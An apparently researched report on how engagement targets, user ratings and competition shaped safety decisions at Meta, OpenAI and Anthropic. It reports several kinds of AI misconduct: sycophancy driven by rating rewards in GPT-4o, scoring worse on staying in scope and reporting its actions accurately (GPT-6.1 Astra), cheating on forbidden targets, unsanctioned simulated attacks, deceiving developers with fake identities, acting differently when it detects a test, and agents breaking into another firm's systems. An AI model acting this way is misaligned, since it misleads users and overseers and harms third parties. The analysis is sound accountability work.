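Regulation was the most effective argument reported in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews. One participant explained that if a single lawyer said a regulation required something, this would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Possible harm to users is hard to quantify, whereas executives already know how to think about the cost of a fine or a lawsuit. The argument also brings in the legal department, which has authority that ethics staff lack.

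Regulation can influence companies before it is in force. According to Deng and colleagues, companies have written internal policies, created specialist roles and set money aside because they expected regulation such as the EU's AI Act. Surveys of practitioners' priorities offer some indirect evidence of the law's influence. Privacy ranked first in all four papers in the review that compared it with concerns such as fairness and transparency, and it also has some of the best-established regulation.

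This is still evidence about what employees believe worked. Measuring the effect of an expected law would require comparing budgets or staffing at firms that expected one with those at similar firms that did not. The effect might also fade if legislators delay or weaken the bill, since it presumably depends on firms continuing to expect the law.

### The risk of surface compliance

Critics object that making a business case for responsible AI produces only as much responsibility as the business needs. Many practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed shared this concern. They thought appeals to profit were more likely to lead to superficial compliance than to real change. Some of those studies describe companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations.

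Ahlawat and colleagues found that the arguments that won support for responsible AI work also narrowed it. A product manager who worked on fairness said that when there was no legal risk and a fix would hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get it done. Another participant's team had worked on making AI systems explainable until it moved to legal compliance. The participant felt the team now served the company rather than the people who would use its products. Arguments about product quality have a similar limit, because they favour problems that affect many users. One engineer wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team resisted because such content was too small a part of the platform to affect the team's main targets.

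Legal requirements can lead to superficial compliance too. Deng and colleagues cite studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. Organisations in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave staff systematic support or assigned people with the expertise to do it. The multitask model predicts something like this whenever a regulator can see only the standard checks.

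Courts may make the problem worse over time. Deng et al. and Ahlawat et al. both draw on the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's work on American anti-discrimination law. Employers responded to vague requirements by setting up offices and procedures, and judges came to treat these as evidence of compliance even where little else had changed. A vague AI law could similarly let companies decide what counts as compliance.

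Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask firms to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found, instead of relying on rigid templates. This would help in cases like the one where a scientist's findings did not matter, because the company would have to explain why it launched anyway. But a firm can decide to launch first and write the justification afterwards, so the regulator would need a way to check when and why the firm made its decision.

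The objection to business arguments is strongest when narrow work replaces broader work, as it did for the explainability team, and weaker when the alternative is no work at all. Many ethics staff cannot order a product team to do anything, and a bias test can still find bias even if it was run only because a lawyer insisted on it.

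## Engagement targets at Facebook and Meta

Interview studies usually don't name the companies their participants work for, so readers cannot compare what employees report with what the company did. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, is a rare case where they can, because journalists, former employees and state attorneys general have made many of its internal records public. For much of the period these records cover, the company's most important proxy metric was engagement, which includes everything people do on the platform, from posting and commenting to simply looking.

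### How engagement became the test

*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), an MIT Technology Review investigation, describes how Facebook built engagement into its engineering. One early measure, L6/7, was the share of people who had logged in on at least six of the past seven days. Teams first tried to raise such numbers by adjusting things like the timing of notifications. Then the company gave its engineers a tool that let them train machine-learning models within days, and by mid-2016 they had trained over a million.

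Before launching a new model, a team tried it on a small group of users and measured the change in likes, comments and shares. If engagement fell too far, the team discarded the model. Teams applied this test to models that ranked posts and to models meant to catch posts that broke Facebook's rules. After a launch, engineers received an alert every few days if likes or comments had dropped, and had to find out why.

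Suppose a model may reduce engagement by at most 0.5%. A change that halves recommendations of extremist groups but reduces engagement by 1% fails, while a change that does almost no good and reduces engagement by 0.1% passes, because the amount of harm prevented doesn't affect the result. Someone senior could still make an exception, but the person proposing the change would have to ask for it.

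In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", particularly between friends and family. He wrote that he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. In September 2021, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal reported, using internal documents, how the company had turned this goal into a score. A like was originally worth one point and a substantial comment 30, adjusted for how close the two people were.

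Leaving those adjustments aside, a holiday photograph with 100 likes and two long comments would score 160, while a political post with 20 likes and 20 long, furious comments would score 620. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts angrier in response. The company weakened part of the formula for posts about politics and health. But in 2020, according to an internal note that Hagey and Horwitz quoted, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change widely if it meant a material loss of these interactions. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing long before the company existed.

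Comments were a reasonable proxy for better relationships, which were Zuckerberg's stated aim, until publishers learned what kind of post attracted them.

### The Responsible AI team

In April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, Facebook set up the team that became Responsible AI. Its leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had run the group that spread machine learning through the company, so he knew the ranking models well. His job was to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. He started with five people, who discussed ideas such as hiding comments with extreme views unless the reader chose to see them. Former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money or support for work that did not help Facebook grow.

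That changed in September 2018. Donald Trump and other Republicans had been accusing Facebook of bias against conservatives. Three weeks after Trump made the accusation on Twitter, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero to ask about bias in the models that moderated content. Bias became the team's top priority, and the team gained staff and money. The work was worth doing, since Facebook was running thousands of models and had tested almost none of them for bias. But Facebook never gave the team a mandate to work on the recommendation models that spread misinformation.

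Others at Facebook who did work on that problem met resistance. According to an internal presentation in 2016, the company's own recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. In 2017 the chief product officer formed a task force on polarisation, which concluded that reducing it would mean accepting lower engagement and described some of its proposals as "antigrowth". Facebook did not adopt most of the task force's proposals, and the group disbanded.

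A former researcher told Hao about a proposal to show less depressing material to users who seemed to be depressed. Leaders hesitated over anything that reduced engagement, even for a reason like this. Employees' performance reviews and salaries depended on completing projects, so they learned to drop the ones that met resistance. (A spokesperson said she could not find any documentation of the proposal.)

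In the multitask example, the firm paid for each hour of delivery. Facebook's reviews, as Hao describes them, could have a similar effect without rewarding engagement. They rewarded finished projects, and leaders decided which projects got finished. An employee who spent six months on a change that executives then blocked had little to show at review time, even if the idea was good. Most such ideas would end when an employee chose another project, leaving no record that anyone had rejected them.

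Leaders strongly backed a different project, which tried to predict whether someone was about to livestream a suicide. It required no change to the ranking models and barely affected engagement. The same former researcher called it "more of a PR stunt" because a few seconds of video are not enough to make such a prediction. Facebook disputed this and said the project had led to more checks on people at risk, but it has not released accuracy figures.

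Hao argues that Facebook steered the team towards work on bias because that work protected the company's growth from hostile regulation. Facebook denied this and said it had built the team because it was "the right thing to do". It also said that the teams with the relevant expertise shared the work on misinformation. However, its chief technology officer had told Hao that the company's practice was to create a dedicated team when a problem was important and poorly defined, as misinformation seems to be.

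Yann LeCun, who had led Facebook's AI research laboratory, disagreed. In tweets that appear in The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021), he blamed American polarisation on cable news and talk radio, and pointed out that it had fallen in other countries where people use Facebook just as much. An experiment during the 2020 US election gives him some support. Academics working with Meta switched some users from a ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that these users spent much less time on the platform but became no less polarised. Three months may be too short to detect a slow effect, and Facebook's leaders did not have this result in 2018, when their own task force told them that engagement and polarisation were linked.

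In November 2023, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in responsible AI and that the staff would still support that work across the company. The move could have helped, because a specialist inside a product team sees problems earlier. But the specialist also reports to a manager with a product to ship, and the earlier interview studies suggest that responsible AI work tends to suffer when such a manager sets the timetable.

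### What journalists disclosed in 2025

In 2025, journalists described three sets of internal documents about later decisions. In each case, Meta disputed what the documents meant more than whether they were real.

In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of product changes before launch. Human reviewers had previously checked whether a change might violate privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with any conditions the team had to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for new or complicated ones. NPR reported that the company was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including risks to young people.

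The danger in automated review is the questionnaire, because the people completing it want to launch and their answers will omit any harm they have not thought of. In terms of the multitask model, the system handles standard checks with little effort but may leave nobody looking for anything else. Automated review could still be sensible for something like a change to the colour of a button.

In August, Jeff Horwitz, by then at Reuters, reported on Meta's internal standards for its chatbots. The document ran to more than 200 pages and had been approved by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist. It allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, although it prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic but said the examples in question were mistaken and inconsistent with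 its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

The document shows what the company's reviewers had approved, but not why. Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's wish to increase engagement with its chatbots. Two of them said Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that account, so it remains an allegation. If it is true, those managers would have known what the chief executive wanted even without a bonus formula.

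Horwitz reported in November that Meta had internally projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Its systems banned an advertiser only when they estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Meta charged higher rates to suspicious advertisers below that threshold, which was supposed to discourage them but also meant it earned more from any who stayed.

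Reuters also reported that in the first half of 2025, the team responsible for vetting questionable advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or $135 million on revenue of about $90 billion. Under such a limit, the team has to stop once it reaches the cap, however harmful the remaining advertisers are. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskiest scam advertisements, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement over them.

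Meta answered that the documents gave a selective view. It said the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements. It also said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 18 months. It may be hard to tell a projection from a limit in a planning document, and only people who worked under the figure could say how strictly managers applied it. But even if Meta's account is right, the company had estimated in advance how much revenue its fight against fraud was likely to cost.

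### The 2026 trials and settlement

The cases that reached court in 2026 concerned the design of Facebook and Instagram and what Meta had told the public about the risks to young people. None depended on these three disclosures. In March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and imposed penalties of $375 million. The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts. *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (Levine, Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that Meta settled a school district's lawsuit in May, before what would have been the first trial of its kind.

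In the largest case, twenty-nine states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and the claims of four went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company put profit ahead of safety by focusing on how often and how long people used its products. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, Associated Press) reports that he told the jury Meta earns nothing from people who put its products down. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to defend the company's record when the two sides settled on 26 August, before the jury reached a verdict.

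The judge questioned the lawyers and approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the states repeat their allegation that Meta misled the public about the dangers of its platforms. Meta maintains that its actions were "reasonable and lawful at all times". The jury never decided which side was right, so nobody has ruled on Béjar's testimony.

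The $17 billion in headlines about Meta's settlement is a maximum. Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and the total rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Meta's own figure of $18 billion apparently includes a separate award to Texas. Some of the safety terms also depend on what rival platforms do, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

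| Term | Meta alone | If other platforms agree |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for users under 18 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Default overnight block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Payments over ten years | $12.19 billion | $17.1 billion |

Only a parent can lift the time limits. Meta must also stop notifications to under-18s at night and during school hours, hide like counts from them, and offer them a feed that does not use personal data to choose what they see. It must detect underage users more reliably and may not make misleading statements about its safety features. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta has six months to make the product changes, which puts the deadline in late February 2027.

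The terms on California's list regulate products and don't restrict the targets Meta sets for its staff, the basis for their reviews and pay, or the tests a new model must pass. For example, hiding the number of likes from teenagers would not by itself stop Meta from using likes to rank posts.

The two-hour daily limit for teenagers may still make engagement targets less valuable to Meta. Once a teenager reaches the limit, a more absorbing feed earns Meta nothing more that day unless a parent lifts it. But the team that runs the feed has as much reason as before to seek another 75 minutes from a teenager who currently spends 45, and the limit does not apply to adults.

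One term requires Meta to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. This creates a new proxy metric, since response time is easier to measure than whether the response was right. A team under pressure could meet the target by rejecting reports quickly.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general. New Mexico failed to get such an auditor in the court order it won against Meta earlier in August (Swift, 2026, in MLex). EU law already requires yearly outside audits of large platforms, and the value of these audits depends a good deal on who chooses and pays the auditor.

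The conditional terms respond to pressure from rivals. If Meta alone limits teenagers to an hour, they may spend the second hour on TikTok, and Meta would lose money without helping them sleep more. Meta's chief legal officer said in a statement in the Daily Journal that "this framework will only work if all our peers join us". That is a fair point about the limits, although it also lets Meta blame its rivals if the limits fail. Meta has mixed incentives to recruit those rivals, because their agreement would cost it almost $5 billion and it would lose another hour of each teenager's day.

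Florida's attorney general called the deal a "weak payoff attempt", according to Eastman (2026), in *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*. The guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Payments that small are unlikely to change how a company operates. But the product terms may cost Meta more than the payments, and thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, as EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes.

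### Did the metric cause the compromises?

Engagement targets probably caused many of the smaller decisions to drop safety measures. When a model failed the engagement test, a team could discard it without asking an executive whether the benefit justified the lost engagement. When employees abandoned unpopular projects to protect their performance reviews, leaders who might have approved those projects never had to decide. Engagement figures also arrived every day, while evidence of harm came from occasional studies that someone had to commission, so even a well-meaning executive would have found the engagement lost to a safety measure easier to see than its benefit.

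The metric explains the large decisions less well. A firm that has set the wrong target by mistake should correct it when it learns of the damage, and Facebook's leaders learned of it repeatedly. They had the figures on extremist groups in 2016 and the task force's proposals in 2018. In November 2018, Zuckerberg published a chart showing that posts attracted more engagement the closer they came to breaking the rules. His remedy was to train more models to find and demote such posts, while the recommendation models went on maximising engagement.

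Zuckerberg could accept a large loss of engagement when he thought the company would benefit. In January 2018, he told investors that showing fewer viral videos had cut the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day, and he defended the change as good for the business in the long run. The proposals that failed would mostly have helped people outside the company, such as users with depression or citizens of a divided country.

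The scam advertisements support the same conclusion. The reported limit there applied directly to lost revenue rather than to a proxy for it, yet the same conflict arose. Replacing engagement with a better measure in 2018 might have saved some of the projects that employees gave up on, but executives protecting revenue would still have had a reason to block the expensive ones.

Much of this evidence comes from former employees and leaked documents. These sources are more likely to describe disputes than cases where leaders quietly approved a safety measure that would reduce engagement or revenue. A fairer test would take every safety proposal that reached Meta's executives, estimate how much each would have reduced engagement and revenue, and compare how well the two estimates predicted which proposals were refused. Meta has the records to do this, and the states' lawyers may have obtained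 some of them.

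## OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update and the weight given to user ratings

Facebook's engineers used engagement to decide which models to keep. In April 2025, OpenAI went further and used a similar proxy metric, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, to train a new version of GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users talked to at the time. The new version flattered people, sometimes dangerously, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

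### How user ratings entered the training

OpenAI's second account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updates a model. Engineers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

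The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to rate a chatbot more highly when it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company called this an early assessment. The ratings were probably an important cause, but not the only one.

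Suppose that version A of a model scores 80 for helpfulness and 60 for user approval, while version B scores 78 and 68. If approval carries a share w of the total weight, the overall scores are

A: 80(1 − w) + 60w = 80 − 20w

B: 78(1 − w) + 68w = 78 − 10w.

B wins once w is above 20%. At 10%, A wins by 78 to 77, and at 30%, B wins by 75 to 74. Nobody at the firm has to decide that flattery matters more than help. Someone only has to raise the weight on approval from 10% to 30%, which can look like a sensible way of listening to users. (The numbers are made up, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights.)

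Now suppose a tester feels that B is slightly off. The formula doesn't count that feeling, so B still wins by a point at 30%. If the tester could deduct two points, A would win. The search for unexpected harms has the same problem in the multitask model.

### The decision to launch

Before launch, the update generally looked good in OpenAI's standard tests of skill and behaviour. It also looked good in an A/B test, which gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. Experienced staff talked to the model as well, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off, although several were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery.

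The Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, but no launch test measured it directly. This was a small case of decoupling of policy from practice. OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the testers' doubts, and it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

The A/B test was a poor check on this mistake. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and how much people used the model, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on those measures. The testers' impressions did not depend on users' ratings, so they deserved more weight than their vagueness suggested.

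The testers' feedback may also have been more specific than OpenAI's account implies. In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. They also reported that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version each day. If this is right, some staff had identified the problem before launch, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results.

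### The withdrawal and the new launch rules

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The BBC reported that when one user told ChatGPT about stopping their medication, it replied "I am so proud of you". By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a short release could affect many people.

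In its first account, on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. In the second, three days later, it described their doubts and said the launch was "the wrong call". It also announced new rules under which problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch. Previously, the company had mostly used its tests for deception to track progress. It promised to add tests for this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some versions before launch.

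The most important change was a promise to block launches based on qualitative evidence "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In the example, this would let a tester stop version B without giving it a score. But OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, or how strongly, so an executive who wants to launch could still decide that the testers' unease was too slight to matter.

The quick withdrawal is some evidence that OpenAI cares about more than approval, but it is fairly weak because users were complaining loudly by then and the company's reputation was suffering. A harder test came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a model it had trained to flatter less. Many users found the new model cold and asked for the old one back, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some of the users who asked had good reasons, such as work that relied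 on the older model. But many people enjoy being flattered, so a firm that corrects its training signals will still face pressure from its customers.

### Computing power, testing time and usage targets

OpenAI had been accused of neglecting safety well before the update. In July 2023, it set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it would spread the work across its research groups, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

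Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received close to 20% and that leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Computing power is easy to count, so the multitask model's measurement problem can't explain the shortfall. If the report is correct, OpenAI's leaders thought the chips were worth more elsewhere.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 and none of what it acquired later. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a promise and 1,000 units three years later, the promised 20 units are 2% of the new total.

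Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run safety tests that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, released in April 2025. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. When it revised its safety framework that month, it similarly said that automated tests could keep up with more frequent releases while experts continued to do "deep dives". The revision also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

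Automation can save a lot of time without making a test worse, but automated tests, like Meta's automated reviews, can miss harms that nobody has thought of. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to automate, and the staff who sensed a problem did so by talking to the model. Cutting the time for such conversations could therefore do more damage than cutting the time for standard tests.

According to the New York Times, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. His message linked to a list of goals, which included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had asked staff to improve ChatGPT through better use of "user signals", after Google's models had begun to catch up. Such signals can be useful if a firm also checks for flattery.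 Neither report explains the April launch, but both suggest that the pressure to please users continued after it.

### Lawsuits over harm to users

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's dependence on it and discussed methods of suicide with him. They also alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o in May 2024, ahead of a Google product. The Washington Post had already reported that testing before the launch took one week, and OpenAI had told the newspaper that it did not cut corners.

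OpenAI denied responsibility in its court response in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using it, and that he had broken the terms of use. Seven more lawsuits that month concerned four other suicides and three people who said the chatbot had harmed their mental health. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

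The complaints in these lawsuits mostly concern the way GPT-4o behaved over many months, including after OpenAI withdrew the April update. Some commentators treat the lawsuits as consequences of that update, but Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before its release. Like the update, the lawsuits raise the question of whether OpenAI gave too much weight to what keeps people talking. If the company has to hand over its test results and internal messages, they could provide better evidence about this than its two public accounts.

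### The pauses in August 2026

More recently, OpenAI delayed a model for safety reasons. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "critical" hacking abilities. Its safety framework then required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities.

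OpenAI was also dealing with an accident that summer, in which AI agents it was running in a test of hacking skills had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

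OpenAI's reported pause stopped some of its work but not all of it. The company says it paused "certain frontier training" and then continued smaller projects under stricter controls. Deepa Seetharaman reported that the pause covered much of its model development. Outsiders have little besides OpenAI's statements for judging how much work stopped.

OpenAI said its new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". They included automated monitoring of the models' activity, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. The 20% promised in 2023 was a separate commitment, for research into controlling much more powerful systems. The company also said it was moving safety work and alignment work, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, to its newly secured systems first. If it did so, safety researchers were better placed than the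 Superalignment team had been when it was asking for chips.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company expected to add the new model to ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

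*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, by Kanchwala, describes two evaluations in which the model did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. An agent that fails both might take a step its user never approved and then conceal it.

The decision had a commercial cost. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it came a day before OpenAI's conference for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected cynics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to release must be powerful. But investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so such a stunt would have been risky.

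OpenAI then argued for stricter rules in general. On the day of the announcement, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month, so giving up GPT-6.1 may have set it back by only weeks, though even a few weeks can matter when customers switch easily between rivals.

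The rest of OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. A watchdog group accused the company of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, which OpenAI disputes. The tests OpenAI relies on are also open to some doubt. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". It had tested models on very hard hacking tasks, with forbidden targets that would let them cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for those targets in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

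Four weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Jackson quotes its findings, including that the model used fake identities to deceive software developers. The institute's tests differed from OpenAI's, and the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. Still, OpenAI's own results had again looked good before outsiders found a serious problem.

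### What differed from 2025

GPT-6.1 Astra scored worse than the old model on OpenAI's tests for honesty and for staying within a task. In 2025, the company's only warning about the GPT-4o update was some testers' feeling that the model was slightly off. Its promise to act on such feelings was the most important of its new launch rules, but the 2026 decision did not test that promise because the warning about Astra came from test scores.

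OpenAI had also given its alignment tests more authority. In 2025, a bad result for deception would not normally have stopped a launch. By September 2026, a model like Astra had to go through what OpenAI describes as "a blocking alignment evaluation process" before staff could use it. Such a rule helps people who want to delay a launch, because they no longer have to persuade an executive that a particular bad result matters.

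Customers' interests had changed too. Many people enjoy flattery, at least for a while, so the 2025 update got good ratings from the people it could harm. But a business that lets an AI agent work on its software is unlikely to want one that lies about what it did. In 2026, OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons both to release models quickly and to make them honest, since it could lose customers over a late model or a dishonest one.

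OpenAI was also under much more outside pressure than in 2025. Its agents had recently broken into another firm's systems, and another accident might have brought regulation or lawsuits. TechSpot noted that the company's August announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against AI companies that did not slow down. In 2025, OpenAI had no comparable reason to expect that an update to a chatbot's personality would cause it serious trouble.

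All of these changed between the two decisions, so no one can say how much each contributed. Jackson thinks that OpenAI made the right choice about GPT-6.1 but that no private company should make it alone, partly because of pressure from rivals. The outside pressure could also fade. If it was the main reason for OpenAI's caution, the company might release a similar model after a year with little such pressure.

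A better test of the 2025 promise would be a model that passes every evaluation and pleases its users, but that a few experienced testers distrust. OpenAI could show how it handles such cases by publishing how often its testers object to a launch, how often it launches anyway, and how often the objections prove right.

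## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal in 2026

OpenAI's 2025 promise to heed its testers left the company a lot of freedom. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had tried to bind itself more tightly in 2023 by promising to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It removed that promise in February 2026, arguing that a company that stopped alone could make the world less safe. In November, it delayed its next model even though it had removed the promise.

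### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first safety framework from a frontier developer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched them to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Once a model passed a threshold, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined because it did not yet know what such models would be able to do.

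Anthropic promised to wait if it could build models faster than it could build the safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the promise in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026): "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

A promise like this one reduces the competition between testing and delivery, because a team that can't launch without a safeguard has to treat building it as part of delivery. In its post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that roughly this happened with ASL-3. To meet that standard, it developed classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost.

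The promise always had an exception. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be binding.

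Anthropic also adjusted its testing requirements. In a 2024 review, still available on its page of past versions (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk to be minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that teams would not rush them.

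In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic decided that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the few employees capable of such a theft hardly affected the risk of someone using the model to make weapons. This may well be right, but when a company relaxes a standard in the month it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the argument or the deadline prompted the change.

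### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. The company kept all its existing safeguards, so the changes concern how it will handle more capable models. Williams and Freund describe the main changes.

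| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause |
| Theft of models by state-backed hackers | Commitment to stronger security for more capable models | Recommendation for the whole industry |
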